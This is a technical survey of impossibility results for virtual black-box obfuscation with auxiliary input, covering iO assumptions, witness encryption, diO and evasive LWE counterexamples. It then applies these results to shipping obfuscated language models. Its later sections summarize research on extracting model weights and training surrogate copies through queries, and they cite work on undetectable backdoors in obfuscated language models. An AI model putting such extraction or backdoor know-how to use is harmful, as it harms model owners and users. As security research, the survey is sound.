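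The LWE scheme of Bellare and Stepanovs is probably the best evidence that one-bit point functions can be obfuscated even with dependent auxiliary input. It relies on a standard assumption and excludes only auxiliary input that gives an efficient algorithm a small but not tiny chance of finding x.

### The clash with grey-box obfuscation

Canetti's assumption is more doubtful because Bellare, Stepanovs and Tessaro (2015) proved in *Contention in Cryptoland* that it is false if virtual grey-box obfuscation is possible for all circuits.

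Let V_x be the program that takes two group elements u and v and outputs 1 if u is not the identity and v = u^x. The auxiliary input z is a grey-box obfuscation of V_x. The attacker receives either (r, r^x) or two random elements and runs z on the pair. The output is 1 in the first case and almost always 0 in the second. This would refute the assumption if no efficient algorithm can compute x from z.

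Suppose some algorithm could recover x from z. An attacker could run it, check the answer by running z on a random u and u raised to that answer, and output 1 if the check passes. If z instead contained a program that always outputs 0, the attacker would never output 1. The grey-box simulator would have to reproduce this difference by querying V_x or the all-zero function, which differ only on pairs (u, v) with v = u^x. Each pair with u not the identity fits exactly one exponent. In a group with p elements, q queries therefore include a matching pair for a random x with probability at most q/p, which is negligible, however long the simulator computes between queries.

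Either virtual grey-box obfuscation for all circuits is impossible or Canetti's assumption is false, and nobody knows which. As with Wee's scheme, one possible repair is to choose the mathematical structure at random instead of fixing it in advance. Here, the obfuscator would pick a group from a large collection. Bellare and colleagues show that the attack still works if a program can check that a given string describes a group from the collection, but they know of collections for which no such check is apparent. They leave open whether grey-box obfuscation for all circuits conflicts with every one-bit scheme that withstands dependent auxiliary input, and not only with Canetti's.

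## What the theorems assume, and whether their auxiliary input is artificial

Both impossibility theorems of Bitansky and colleagues are conditional. Theorem 4.1 assumes witness encryption, and Theorem 4.2 assumes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). In early 2014, cryptographers had only candidate constructions of both tools, none of them proved secure under well-studied assumptions. There is now much stronger evidence that iO exists, and therefore that the assumptions of both theorems hold.

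### The evidence for iO

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built iO for all circuits and proved it secure under four assumptions.

- **Groups with a pairing (SXDH).** Two groups of the same prime order come with an efficient map, called a pairing, which takes one element from each group and multiplies their hidden exponents. In either group, someone who sees g^a and g^b still cannot tell g^(ab) from a random element.
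- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Linear equations with small random errors are hard to solve, as the compute-and-compare obfuscators also assume.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN).** Here the errors are rare instead of small. With ℓ unknowns, only a fraction 1/ℓ^δ of the equations are wrong, for some constant δ between 0 and 1, but the size of each error is random. With 10,000 unknowns and δ = 1/2, one equation in 100 is wrong.
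- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** The generator stretches n random bits to n^(1+τ) bits that look random, for some constant τ above 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. With n = 10,000 and τ = 1/4, the output has 100,000 bits.

All four problems must be hard even for attackers whose running time grows faster than every polynomial but more slowly than a true exponential. If they are hard only for polynomial-time attackers, the paper obtains functional encryption, a weaker tool in which a key reveals one chosen function of an encrypted message.

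These assumptions are enough for both 2014 theorems. iO for all circuits covers the programs in the proof of Theorem 4.2 and also gives witness encryption. The generator gives the puncturable pseudorandom function (PRF). So if even one PRF family had a VBB obfuscator secure with independent auxiliary input, at least one of the four assumptions would be false.

Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025) write in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* that later work needs only three assumptions: one about groups with a pairing, LPN, and either a similar generator or a sparse version of LPN.

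### Quantum computers

Every construction of iO with a proof from well-studied assumptions uses pairings, which a large quantum computer could break. Theorem 4.2 still shows that no ordinary simulator can match an ordinary attacker. But a simulator with a quantum computer might extract the secret key from the auxiliary input z, and then the proof fails. To cover quantum simulators, the theorem needs an iO scheme that resists quantum attack.

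Most attempts to build one use lattice problems such as LWE. The obfuscator hides the circuit inside a homomorphic encryption, so that anyone can compute an encrypted table of its outputs. The user also needs a hint that opens this table and nothing else. The hint is correlated with the encryption, so each scheme requires a new assumption that the encryption stays secure when the attacker has the hint. Hsieh and colleagues review these assumptions:

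| Assumption | Known weakness |
|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness | Counterexample that exploits the hints |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | Counterexample that exploits what the hints leak about the errors |
| Subspace flooding | Attack on the hints |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | Counterexample that exploits what the hints leak about the errors |
| Circular security with random opening (their own) | None known |

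A counterexample here shows only that the assumption is false for some way of filling in the details, so the actual scheme may still be secure. In their own assumption, the hint is a random sample of the randomness that could have produced a particular encryption of zero. They prove that the hint looks random on its own, and they argue that it leaks nothing obvious about the errors. The assumption dates from 2025, so researchers have had little time to attack it.

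*Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, December 2025) still described all lattice-based candidates as resting on new, non-standard assumptions, many of them broken. It reduces the problem to obfuscating PRFs, assuming only LWE.

### Witness encryption

Witness encryption seems easier to achieve than iO, so Theorem 4.1 might still hold even if iO is impossible. But Garg, Hajiabadi and colleagues (2025), who work on more efficient schemes for particular kinds of puzzle, say that general-purpose witness encryption requires strong assumptions and is highly inefficient.

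Attempts at a practical general scheme have gone badly. In February 2026, *Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs* (Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026) proposed one that encodes the puzzle in the determinant of a matrix. In August, three of the same researchers and a fourth colleague published two attacks on schemes of this type in *Breaking ADP-Based Witness Encryption* (El Gebali, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026). They recovered the hidden message from one variant and confirmed both attacks in practice. Jo (2026) published a separate analysis the same month, *Cryptanalysis of a Candidate Witness Encryption Scheme for Affine Determinant Programs*.

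These failures do not weaken Theorem 4.1, which only needs some scheme to exist, but they do affect whether an attacker could hold such a z today. In the one-megabyte example, the puzzle involves running an eight-million-bit program on 62,501 inputs, and making a lock for it is probably far beyond what anyone can do now.

Theorem 4.2 could also rely on a weaker assumption than iO. Its proof needs a keyed function that anyone with an m-bit program can evaluate on that program's list of outputs, but whose value on a list that no such program produces still looks random. A witness PRF has this property, with the program as the witness. Using one would weaken the assumption only formally, because general-purpose witness PRFs are so far known only from assumptions that also imply iO, as Bhadauria, Branco and colleagues (2026) note.

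### The charge that the auxiliary input is contrived

Even someone who accepts every assumption may doubt that the theorems matter, because few attackers would have the auxiliary input in practice. In Theorem 4.2, the attacker holds an obfuscated program that runs other programs on a long list of inputs and applies a secret function to the results.

Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and two colleagues made this objection in 2014 to the results that followed Goldwasser and Kalai's. In *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, they write that "the impossibility result constructs some contrived auxiliary input", and that this input "is itself an obfuscated circuit". They think it may be possible to VBB-obfuscate most natural functions when the attacker holds most natural kinds of auxiliary input.

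They also suggest how to recognise the dangerous cases. In every known attack, the attacker feeds the obfuscated program's code into another program, which may be the hidden function itself or a function contained in z. If a particular function and z offer no obvious way to do this, they consider it reasonable to assume that VBB obfuscation is possible. Some obfuscators meet the VBB definition in an idealised model of multilinear maps, where attackers can use the obfuscated code only through a few fixed operations. Garg and colleagues find this hard to interpret, because the known attacks use the code in ways the model does not allow.

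The objection that the auxiliary input is artificial is stronger against some theorems than others. In Goldwasser and Kalai's Theorem 8, the auxiliary input z is mainly Alice's program, which she issued for her own reasons. The artificial part is the filter that makes both programs require a witness.

The z of Theorem 4.2 could also have an innocent use. Suppose the organiser of a programming contest publishes an obfuscated tester that runs any program below a size limit on a standard list of inputs, then outputs a short tag computed from the results with a secret key. Contestants can prove their results without sending in their code. If the list of correct outputs is too long to fit into a program below the size limit, this tester does the same job as z. Someone with an obfuscated copy of a rival's program could run the tester on that copy to get a valid tag, while someone who could only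 query the program could not.

### One simulator for every attacker

Bitansky and colleagues reply to the objection by removing auxiliary input from the definition altogether. The 2001 definition promises a simulator for each attacker but does not require that anyone be able to find it. They consider a stronger definition with a universal simulator, a single efficient algorithm S that receives the attacker's code and can query the hidden circuit C. For every efficient attacker A, every predicate π and every circuit C in the family,

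$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(C)) = \pi(C)] - \Pr[S^{C}(A) = \pi(C)]\Big| \le \mu(k),$$

where μ is negligible and k is the security parameter. The attacker has no extra string z in this definition. Lemma 3.1 states that an obfuscator meets it exactly when the obfuscator is VBB-secure with dependent auxiliary input.

To prove the first direction, suppose that O has a universal simulator S, and take any attacker A that expects an auxiliary input z.

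1. For each z, write z into the code of A. The result is an attacker A_z that needs no auxiliary input and behaves exactly as A does when given z.
2. Build a simulator for A that works as follows. When it receives z, it writes out the code of A_z, gives this code to S, and passes S's queries on to C.
3. S matches A_z on every C, so the new simulator matches A on every C and every z.

The string z may depend on C, because S has to match every attacker, including one whose code contains a string computed from C.

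For the opposite direction, suppose that O withstands dependent auxiliary input.

1. Let A\* be the attacker that treats its auxiliary input as the code of a program and runs that program on O(C).
2. By assumption, A\* has a simulator S\* that works for every C and every z.
3. Take any attacker B without auxiliary input, and let z be the code of B. A\* now outputs exactly what B outputs on O(C).
4. S\*, given the code of B and queries to C, therefore matches B. Since the choice of S\* did not depend on B, it is a universal simulator.

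A\* must run in time bounded by a fixed polynomial, but B may need longer. The paper therefore supplies B as a circuit, so that a slower B has longer code and A\* runs in time polynomial in the length of its input.

Lemma 3.2 is the same statement for a randomly drawn C, with the same proof. A universal simulator that succeeds on average exists exactly when the obfuscator is secure on average against independent auxiliary input. The auxiliary input is independent here because the attacker's code is fixed before C is drawn. Yair Oren proved the corresponding equivalence for zero-knowledge proofs in 1987.

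A universal simulator has to use the attacker's code without being designed for that attacker. For the attacker in Theorem 4.2, the simulator cannot have the secret key s written into it, and would have to extract s from the obfuscated program, which iO prevents.

### What a security proof loses without one

Suppose a company publishes an obfuscated program that contains a PRF key and wants to prove that nobody can use the code to predict the PRF on a new input. Roughly, the proof would be that if a hacker could do this, a simulator could do it with only queries to the program, which would break a PRF believed to be secure.

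With a universal simulator S, this proof is constructive. Anyone who obtains the hacker's program can give it to S and get a working attack on the PRF, so nobody knows how to write the program unless they also know how to attack the PRF.

Without a universal simulator, the proof shows only that an attack on the PRF exists. A hacker could break the company's program, and the PRF might still be secure in practice because nobody can find the simulator that the definition promises. Bitansky and colleagues point out that, under the 2001 definition, an attacker could break the obfuscation in practice without giving anyone a method for breaking the assumptions behind it.

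This reply answers part of the objection. Cryptographers usually consider a system broken even if the attacker is peculiar, and the lemmas turn a peculiar z into a peculiar attacker. Under the stated assumptions, no general method can convert every attack on an obfuscated PRF into one that uses only queries. But the harmful attacker still contains an obfuscated program that somebody had to build. The equivalence gives no reason to think that an ordinary attacker without such a program can learn anything from a particular obfuscated program.

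### Differing-inputs obfuscation

Garg and colleagues called such auxiliary input contrived, but they also used a contrived auxiliary input to argue against differing-inputs obfuscation (diO), a stronger notion than iO that Barak and colleagues also proposed in 2001. diO requires the obfuscated forms of two circuits to be indistinguishable whenever no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the circuits differ, even if they compute different functions. In the version with auxiliary input, the attacker has a string z both when looking for a differing input and when trying to tell the two obfuscated circuits apart.

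Their counterexample uses a signature scheme with signing key sk and public verification key vk. For b = 0 or 1, the circuit C_b contains vk, takes a message and a signature, and outputs b if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. C₀ and C₁ differ only on valid signatures, so finding a differing input means forging a signature.

The auxiliary input is an obfuscated program that contains sk. When someone submits a circuit C′, the program works in three steps:

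1. Compute a short hash m of the code of C′.
2. Sign m with sk to get a signature σ.
3. Run C′ on (m, σ) and output the resulting bit.

An attacker who submits an obfuscated C_b gets b back every time, so no obfuscator can make C₀ and C₁ indistinguishable. It remains to show that the auxiliary input does not help anyone find a valid signature.

Garg and colleagues prove that someone who can only query the program in z has a negligible chance of producing a valid signature. Each query reveals at most one bit about the signature on a new message, because nobody can find two circuits with the same hash. Suppose that an attacker makes q queries and then produces a valid signature with probability ε. A forger can run this attacker, answer one randomly chosen query with a coin toss, and answer the others using legitimately obtained signatures. The coin toss is right half the time, and with probability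 at least 1/q the attacker's final signature is on a message that the forger never had signed. The forger therefore succeeds with probability at least about ε/(2q), which must be negligible if the signature scheme is secure.

But the attacker holds this program's obfuscated code and is not limited to queries. Garg and colleagues therefore have to conjecture that some obfuscator, signature scheme and hash function together keep anyone from getting a valid signature out of z. Either this conjecture or general-purpose diO with auxiliary input must be false, and they admit that they cannot say objectively which.

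They favour the conjecture because it is falsifiable. Once the schemes are fixed, a tester can generate the keys, give z to an attacker, and check whether the attacker's signature is valid. Nobody knows of a successful attack. An attack on diO is harder to confirm, because one would also have to show that no efficient algorithm can find a differing input, so they call general-purpose diO implausible rather than impossible.

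The same auxiliary input works against extractable witness encryption, where anyone who can break the encryption can also find a witness. The puzzle is vk, and any signed message is a witness. The attacker writes a small circuit that tries to decrypt a given ciphertext with the witness it receives, and submits this circuit to z. The program in z runs the circuit on a real signature and returns the hidden bit without revealing the signature. Devadas, Jain and colleagues (2025) reported that neither diO nor extractable witness encryption was known from standard assumptions.

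The counterexample does not affect Theorem 4.1, which needs only ordinary witness encryption. It does not affect iO either, because C₀ and C₁ compute different functions.

### Making the random choices public

Yuval Ishai, Omkant Pandey and Amit Sahai responded with a narrower notion called public-coin differing-inputs obfuscation, in which the attacker also sees all the random choices used to make the two circuits and the auxiliary input. The counterexample fails under this definition because the random choices determine sk. The attacker can use sk to sign a message and find a differing input, so the definition no longer requires the obfuscated circuits to look alike.

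The same restriction on VBB obfuscation would stop the attacks in both 2014 theorems. In Theorem 4.2, the simulator would receive the random choices behind z, which include the key s, and could compute the leaked bit from its queries. In Theorem 4.1, it would know the coin toss b. Even if the lock contained a fact about C instead of b, the simulator could query C to get the puzzle, encrypt 0 and 1 with the same random choices, and check which result equals z.

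However, the restricted definition no longer covers Bob, because Alice did not give him the random choices behind her program, which include her secret key. Whenever z is someone else's ciphertext, obfuscated program or public key, the random choices behind it are secret.

### Evasive LWE

Since 2022, cryptographers have met the same problem in an assumption unrelated to VBB obfuscation. Hoeteck Wee and Rotem Tsabary independently proposed evasive LWE as a stronger form of LWE, and others soon used it for witness encryption and obfuscating programs with random-looking outputs.

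In ordinary LWE, an attacker sees a public matrix B and the vector sB + e, where s is secret and e is a vector of small random errors. The assumption is that sB + e looks random. In evasive LWE, the attacker also receives a matrix K with small entries such that BK equals another matrix P. Multiplying by K gives

$$(sB + e)K = sP + eK,$$

which is another set of noisy equations about s. Evasive LWE states, roughly, that K is useful only for this multiplication. More precisely, suppose that sB + e and sP + e′ together look random when e′ is a fresh error. Then sB + e must still look random to someone who has K.

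An algorithm called the sampler chooses P and may give the attacker an auxiliary string. The attacker sees the sampler's random choices in the public-coin version but not in the private-coin version.

Wee suggested in 2022 that an obfuscated program used as the auxiliary string could break private-coin evasive LWE, and he and two colleagues later worked out the attack. *A Note on Obfuscation-based Attacks on Private-coin Evasive LWE* (Huang, Hung and Yamada, 2025) shows that this attack does not work as stated, and then repairs it. The repaired attack needs only ordinary LWE and a version of witness encryption that also hides the problem instance, instead of the idealised obfuscation used in the original.

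Some counterexamples do not use an obfuscated program. Brzuska, Ünal and Woo refuted three private-coin variants using only standard LWE. One kind of counterexample applies when the attacker in the "suppose" part of the assumption does not see P, so the sampler can hide a secret in P. The attacker who receives K then multiplies B by K to obtain P and reads the secret.

In 2025, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, in *Evasive LWE*, published attacks on further private-coin versions, and also one on the public-coin version, where nothing about the sampler is secret. Let the modulus be q = pr for two primes p and r. The sampler picks a random matrix D and sets P = pD, and s has small entries. The attacker computes

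$$(sB + e)K = p \cdot sD + eK \pmod q$$

and takes the remainder modulo p. The term with D disappears, leaving eK.

For example, if p = 1,009 and r = 1,013, then q = 1,022,117. If one entry of sD is 345 and the corresponding entry of eK is −17, the attacker sees 1,009 × 345 − 17 = 348,088. The remainder modulo 1,009 is 992, which is congruent to −17. With enough such entries, the attacker can solve linear equations for e, which would not be possible if sB + e were truly random.

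The "suppose" part of the assumption still holds in this example if the fresh error e′ is much larger than p, because an error that large hides the fact that all entries of sP are combinations of multiples of p. The attack therefore depends on making the fresh error larger than the real error eK, which Wee had advised against.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that evasive LWE is too general as stated, and they recommend restrictions such as keeping the fresh error no larger than the real one and using a fixed circuit design that the sampler cannot exploit. They compare some of the attacks to the impossibility of VBB obfuscation and to a similar result about random oracles, which are idealised hash functions that answer every new input with a random value. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Most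 cryptographers still regard a proof with a random oracle as good evidence that a natural scheme is secure.

The restrictions are reasonable for evasive LWE because the sampler is usually part of the construction, so the scheme's designers choose P and the errors and have no reason to make their own scheme insecure. Garg and colleagues make the same distinction for diO. They consider most of its applications still plausible because each fixes its own auxiliary input. The exceptions they name are those where the auxiliary input comes from outside.

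For VBB obfuscation, whether the auxiliary input z is artificial also depends on who supplies it. If the obfuscated program is one component of a protocol and the designer controls every other message the attacker sees, the designer can check that none of those messages acts as a lock. Carol cannot run this check on any other information Bob has.

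## Whether the theorems reach neural networks

A company may want customers to run its language model on their own machines without giving them the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. If it ships the model as obfuscated code, each customer is in Bob's position. The customer can run the program at will, and the company cannot control what other information the customer has.

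*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes one honest way to produce an obfuscated network. The owner trains the network as usual, converts it into a Boolean circuit, applies indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and converts the result back into a network. This provides only the iO guarantee. Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation would also ensure that the file reveals no more than querying the model online does.

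Neither Goldwasser and Kalai nor Bitansky and colleagues discuss neural networks. Applying their definitions to a model requires deciding what the family is, what counts as auxiliary input and how much entropy the answers have. These decisions and the related arithmetic are inferences from the definitions, not published theorems.

### What the family is

The owner of a pseudorandom function (PRF) selects it from a public family by picking a key. A trained model has no key, but its training includes secret or random choices that can serve the same purpose.

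One natural family is all the models one could get by fine-tuning a single base model, that is, by training it further on new data. The base weights and the training recipe are public. The owner's private data and the random choices during training determine which model results.

Another family consists of all training runs on one public data set. Only the seed is secret, the number from which the training program derives the starting weights and the order of the data. Such a family can be too small for obfuscation to protect. If the seed has 32 bits, training is exactly reproducible, and one run takes a second, as it might for a small classifier, then a thousand machines could rebuild all of the roughly 4.3 billion members in about 50 days. A few queries would then identify the right one. With a 128-bit seed, this search is infeasible.

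The definitions also describe what happens as programs grow. Bitansky and colleagues use a single number k for both the size of the circuit and the level of security, which they remark is harmless in an impossibility proof. But a model on sale has one fixed size, and the terms "polynomial" and "super-polynomial" don't apply to an attack on a single fixed program. So strictly speaking, the theorems prove nothing about one particular model, although the counting argument behind them works at any fixed size.

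### Sorting the attacker's knowledge

For a fixed family, a string is independent if that exact string could have existed before the owner sampled the model from the family. The table assumes the hidden program is a private fine-tune of a public base model.

| What the customer also holds | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public base model | Independent | Every member of the family starts from it |
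| A public collection of documents from which any owner might choose training data | Independent | It existed before the owner chose |
| The list of documents the owner actually chose | Dependent | The choice helps to determine the member |
| Another company's fine-tune of the same base model on its own data | Independent | The two companies share no secrets, like Alice and Carol |
| A 4-bit or 8-bit quantization (a version with rounded weights) of the same secret weights | Dependent | It comes from the hidden model |
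| A second obfuscated release, or a further fine-tune, of the same secret weights | Dependent | It comes from the hidden model |
| Someone else's log of prompts and answers | Dependent | It comes from the hidden model, though a simulator could send the same prompts |

Some entries depend on the choice of family. If the family were all models anyone might train, the base model would count as dependent, because it is very close to the hidden weights.

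Neither label shows whether a string is dangerous. The theorems prove that some auxiliary input z defeats a given obfuscator, but they don't prove that a public base model is such an input.

Bob's travel and recruiting programs are much like two versions of a company's secret weights, a 4-bit one shipped for phones and an 8-bit one for laptops. A guarantee that each file is secure on its own does not cover a customer who has both. Alice could use a new key for each program, but the company would have to train a separate model for each version, and the problem returns with every update.

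The two versions have the same weights only up to rounding, whereas Alice's programs share exactly the same key. This difference doesn't matter under the definition, because a dependent z may be related to the hidden program in any way.

More importantly, an ordinary second release does not test other programs. In every known attack, as Garg and colleagues observed, the attacker feeds the obfuscated code into another program. The code would probably be too long to paste into a language model's prompt. A model that reads up to 131,072 tokens (word pieces), from a vocabulary of the same size, takes in at most about 2.2 million bits. A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each is 32 billion bits long, more than 14,000 times too much. A second release is therefore unlikely to serve as the other program in such an attack, though nobody has proved that it leaks nothing another way.

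### Models that draw their own coins

Language models usually pick each token at random, using probabilities the network computes. Whether the theorems apply depends on the source of this randomness.

The owner can put a secret PRF key s into the program and have it use f_s(prompt) as the coins for answering each prompt, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Goldwasser and Kalai treated randomised signing programs this way, and their argument carries over, with substitute answers generated from fresh, truly random coins. If no single answer has probability above 2^-100, the substitute answers to t prompts have at least 100t bits of min-entropy. The family therefore has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, and both theorems of Bitansky and colleagues rule out VBB obfuscation for it under their assumptions.

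This argument barely depends on the weights and would work just as well if the company had published them and kept only s secret. For such a model, the theorems show that having the code gives some advantage connected with the exact answers that s produces, but they do not show that the code reveals anything the network learned in training. The same is true of networks with a cryptographic function built in on purpose, which the theorems cover because of that function.

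The argument doesn't work if the user supplies the coins along with the prompt, because the input then determines the answer and there are no fresh coins to swap in. This is probably the usual case on a customer's own device, because an app would normally take its coins from the device's random number generator, which the customer controls. The argument also doesn't work for a model that always chooses the most likely token. Models of both kinds may still have high pseudo-entropy, but it would have to come from the trained network itself.

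### Deterministic models

Whether the answers of a deterministic trained network have enough pseudo-entropy appears to be an open question.

Some theorems about learning suggest that the impossibility theorems might apply to neural networks. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, studied networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that no efficient algorithm can learn all such networks of a certain constant depth, even if it may query any input and only has to find an approximate copy, because some of these networks compute pseudorandom functions (PRFs). The result assumes either the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption about groups, or the hardness of learning with errors (LWE).

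But a few such members are enough to make a whole class hard, and training may never produce them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about similar theorems on threshold networks, which show that expressive classes can encode cryptographically hard problems, not that practical networks are impossible to learn. Chen and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm can learn networks with only one hidden layer from queries.

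Ordinary language models also provide evidence. For each prompt, a model computes one log-probability for every token in its vocabulary, and its last layers force these numbers onto a high-dimensional ellipse that differs from model to model. Anyone with the weights can compute the ellipse directly. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated that someone with only query access would need 8,394,752 outputs to find the ellipse of Llama 3 8B. For a 70-billion-weight model priced like GPT-4 Turbo, the queries would cost over $16 million, and by a rough extrapolation the computation would take thousands of years.

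This is a large practical gap between holding the weights and querying the model, but it is only polynomial, and the paper calls it "far from a cryptographic security guarantee". A simulator may take any polynomial amount of time, so the VBB definition treats the ellipse as something a user could learn from queries, however much computation that takes. A distinguisher could find the ellipse too, so substitutes would have to lie on it, but for a network of width 8,192 that still lets 8,191 numbers in each output vary freely.

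Some services reveal only the ranking of tokens by probability. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed that a full ranking from one model is almost certainly impossible for any other model to produce. They also proved that finding a final layer that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard. In a small test, they generated rankings from a random 128-by-64 matrix and tried to fit a second matrix to them. The fitting generally failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48, it succeeded in three of five attempts, but each time the fitted matrix could produce none of 2,000 further rankings from the original.

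This looks like the gap the theorems need, since having many outputs did not yield a short program that reproduces the rest. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and trained models may be much easier. The same paper found that full rankings reveal the final layer approximately, which would probably be enough to recognise most random substitutes. It leaves open whether someone without the weights could forge a model's outputs.

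However, attackers can copy some trained networks from queries alone, and a family that an efficient algorithm can learn exactly does not have super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports a complete attack of this kind on image classifiers with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The attack recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. The largest of these networks has only about 25,000 weights, and the attackers knew the architecture and received raw outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

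An attacker who sees only the predicted label has a harder task. Earlier attacks had seemed to work in polynomial time in this setting, but they may have to observe a neuron switching on or off. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed that these switches become exponentially harder to observe as the network gets deeper. They propose a method that avoids part of the problem by using interactions between layers.

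Counting bits raises a more serious doubt about pseudo-entropy. A deterministic model's answers are a function of its weights, so if the weights take up 32 billion bits, the answers have at most 32 billion bits of min-entropy, however many prompts are on the list. The obfuscated program is presumably at least as long as the weights, and the theorems need substitutes with more min-entropy than the program has bits. The theorems therefore apply only if the answers look more random than they can be. A PRF's outputs look this way by design, but nobody trains a language model to do this, and training mostly pushes its answers towards regular patterns.

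A public base model is another reason to doubt that the theorems apply to neural networks. A distinguisher can run the base model on every prompt in I and compare its answers with the list. A substitute answer that differs from the base model's looks suspicious on prompts where the private fine-tune would usually agree with its base. All the min-entropy then has to come from prompts where the two models disagree.

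Most deterministic trained models therefore probably fall outside both theorems. This does not mean they can be obfuscated, and the same is true of signature schemes that allow only one valid signature for each message.

### The size of the lock

The theorems do apply to a model that draws its coins from a secret PRF, and we can estimate how large the auxiliary input would have to be. The earlier example model has 8 billion weights of 4 bits each, so it is 32 billion bits long, or 4 gigabytes. We generously assume that obfuscation does not make it longer.

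Bitansky and colleagues measure a program's size as a circuit, and a circuit that runs this model would be much larger than the model's weights. It is more efficient for the maker of the lock to count programs made up of weights and short public code to run them. The counting argument still works, because the weights have at most 2^32,000,000,000 settings.

If each answer has 100 bits of min-entropy, the list must contain at least

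$$\frac{32{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100} = 320{,}000{,}000$$

prompts, and two more for a safety margin of 128 bits. An obfuscator that doubled the length of the program would double the list.

An answer has 100 bits of min-entropy if, for example, it is 100 tokens long and the model never gives any token a probability above 1/2. A short story might come close to this. The answer to a request to add two numbers has almost none, because nearly all the probability is on one answer. If the model answers only yes or no, each answer has at most one bit, and the list needs 32 billion prompts.

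The lock has to check all 320 million answers inside the auxiliary input. At 100 tokens each, this means generating 32 billion tokens. Each token takes about 8 billion multiply-add operations. If each operation takes a few dozen logic gates, the total is roughly 10^22 gates, about 20 billion times the work in the one-megabyte example.

Without cryptography, the check is feasible. Thirty chips that each perform 10^14 multiplications and additions a second could finish it in about a day. Collecting the answers, 32 billion tokens in all, would cost $32,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. But witness encryption or iO would have to protect every gate of the computation, and even the one-megabyte example is probably too large for either.

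Storing a 256-bit hash of the answers instead of the answers themselves would shrink the lock but break the proof. There are so many possible programs that some program would almost certainly produce answers with the right hash, even after the swap to substitutes. Witness encryption would then no longer guarantee that the bit stays hidden.

In Theorem 4.2, which concerns independent auxiliary input, the lock contains no answers, but its padding grows with the list of answers. With one 128-bit label for each of at least 32 billion bits, the padding is at least 512 gigabytes before obfuscation.

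Some owners fine-tune only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the base model unchanged. If the owner obfuscates only the adapter and the coin key, the lock can contain the public base model and take only the obfuscated part as input. If that part is 100 million bits long, about one million prompts are enough for the attack. Obfuscating less code therefore makes the attack easier, though it is still far from practical.

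The definition requires an obfuscated program to give exactly the same output as the original. Models often fail to do this because different chips round numbers differently, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. Small changes to a model's weights can also change its output. Finlayson and colleagues changed a model by a single training step that moved no weight by more than 0.000122, and the model could no longer produce any of the full token rankings they tested.

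With 320 million prompts, an error rate of one in a million would make 320 answers wrong and keep the lock shut. A lock made with witness encryption can avoid this by accepting any program that gets 99% of the answers right. Each prompt still contributes almost 99 bits after accounting for all the ways to choose the wrong 1%, so about 324 million prompts are enough. The lock of Theorem 4.2 can't tolerate any errors, because it feeds the whole list of answers into a PRF, and changing a single answer changes the result unpredictably.

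### What would leak

If someone could build such a lock, a customer with the obfuscated model would learn one bit from the lock. With dependent auxiliary input, the lock's maker chooses the bit, which could indicate whether a certain hospital's records were in the private training data. With independent auxiliary input, the bit is pseudorandom and computed from the model's answers, and it shows at most that the customer has a copy of the model.

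Neither theorem gives a way to recover the weights. Someone could build many locks to pass on a long secret, even the weights, one bit at a time. But to pass on the weights, that person would need to know them already and could simply publish them. An obfuscator might fail the VBB definition for every model with its own secret coins and still keep the weights and training data hidden.

The size of the lock does not protect any existing product either. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports an attack that needs no lock and extracts close copies of models from several earlier schemes for scrambling weights on users' devices. The attack uses regularities that those schemes leave in the rows and columns of the weight matrices.

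## What related models and training data give an attacker through queries alone

A customer who wants to copy a model without reading its code can send it thousands of questions and train their own model, called a surrogate, on the answers. If the owner built the private model (called the victim in this literature) from a public base model, the customer can start from the same base model.

VBB obfuscation does not guarantee protection against an attacker training a surrogate model through queries, because the simulator can send the same queries, has the same base model and training data, and so can train the same surrogate. An attack counts against the obfuscation only if reading the code gives the attacker more than the queries, base model and training data do.

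An obfuscator cannot reduce what an attacker can learn from queries alone, because the obfuscated program must give the same answers as the original. Moving a model onto customers' machines may let an attacker learn more. An online service can charge for each answer, cap the number per day and look for suspicious traffic. A customer running the program locally avoids these controls and, at ten answers a second, can get 10,000 answers in 17 minutes and six million in a week.

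Experiments can only give a lower bound on the baseline, because the simulator may be any efficient algorithm, whereas an experiment tries a few training methods with a fixed number of queries. If the victim is 10 percentage points more accurate than the best surrogate so far, obfuscation could be protecting at most those 10 points, as measured by accuracy, and a better query attack would shrink the gap.

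### The same queries with two base models

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest measurement, because it gave every attacker 10,000 queries and changed only the base model. The victims are five image classifiers built on one public vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each task, the owner trains an adapter using low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

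The attacker knows the names of the classes but has none of the owner's pictures. In the paper's own attack, a language model writes descriptions of, for example, a particular bird species in various poses and settings, and an image generator draws them. The attacker sends the pictures to the victim model and trains an adapter on the victim's answers to build a surrogate. A second version uses fewer queries by sending only pictures that the surrogate classifies with low confidence or puts in a class other than the intended one.

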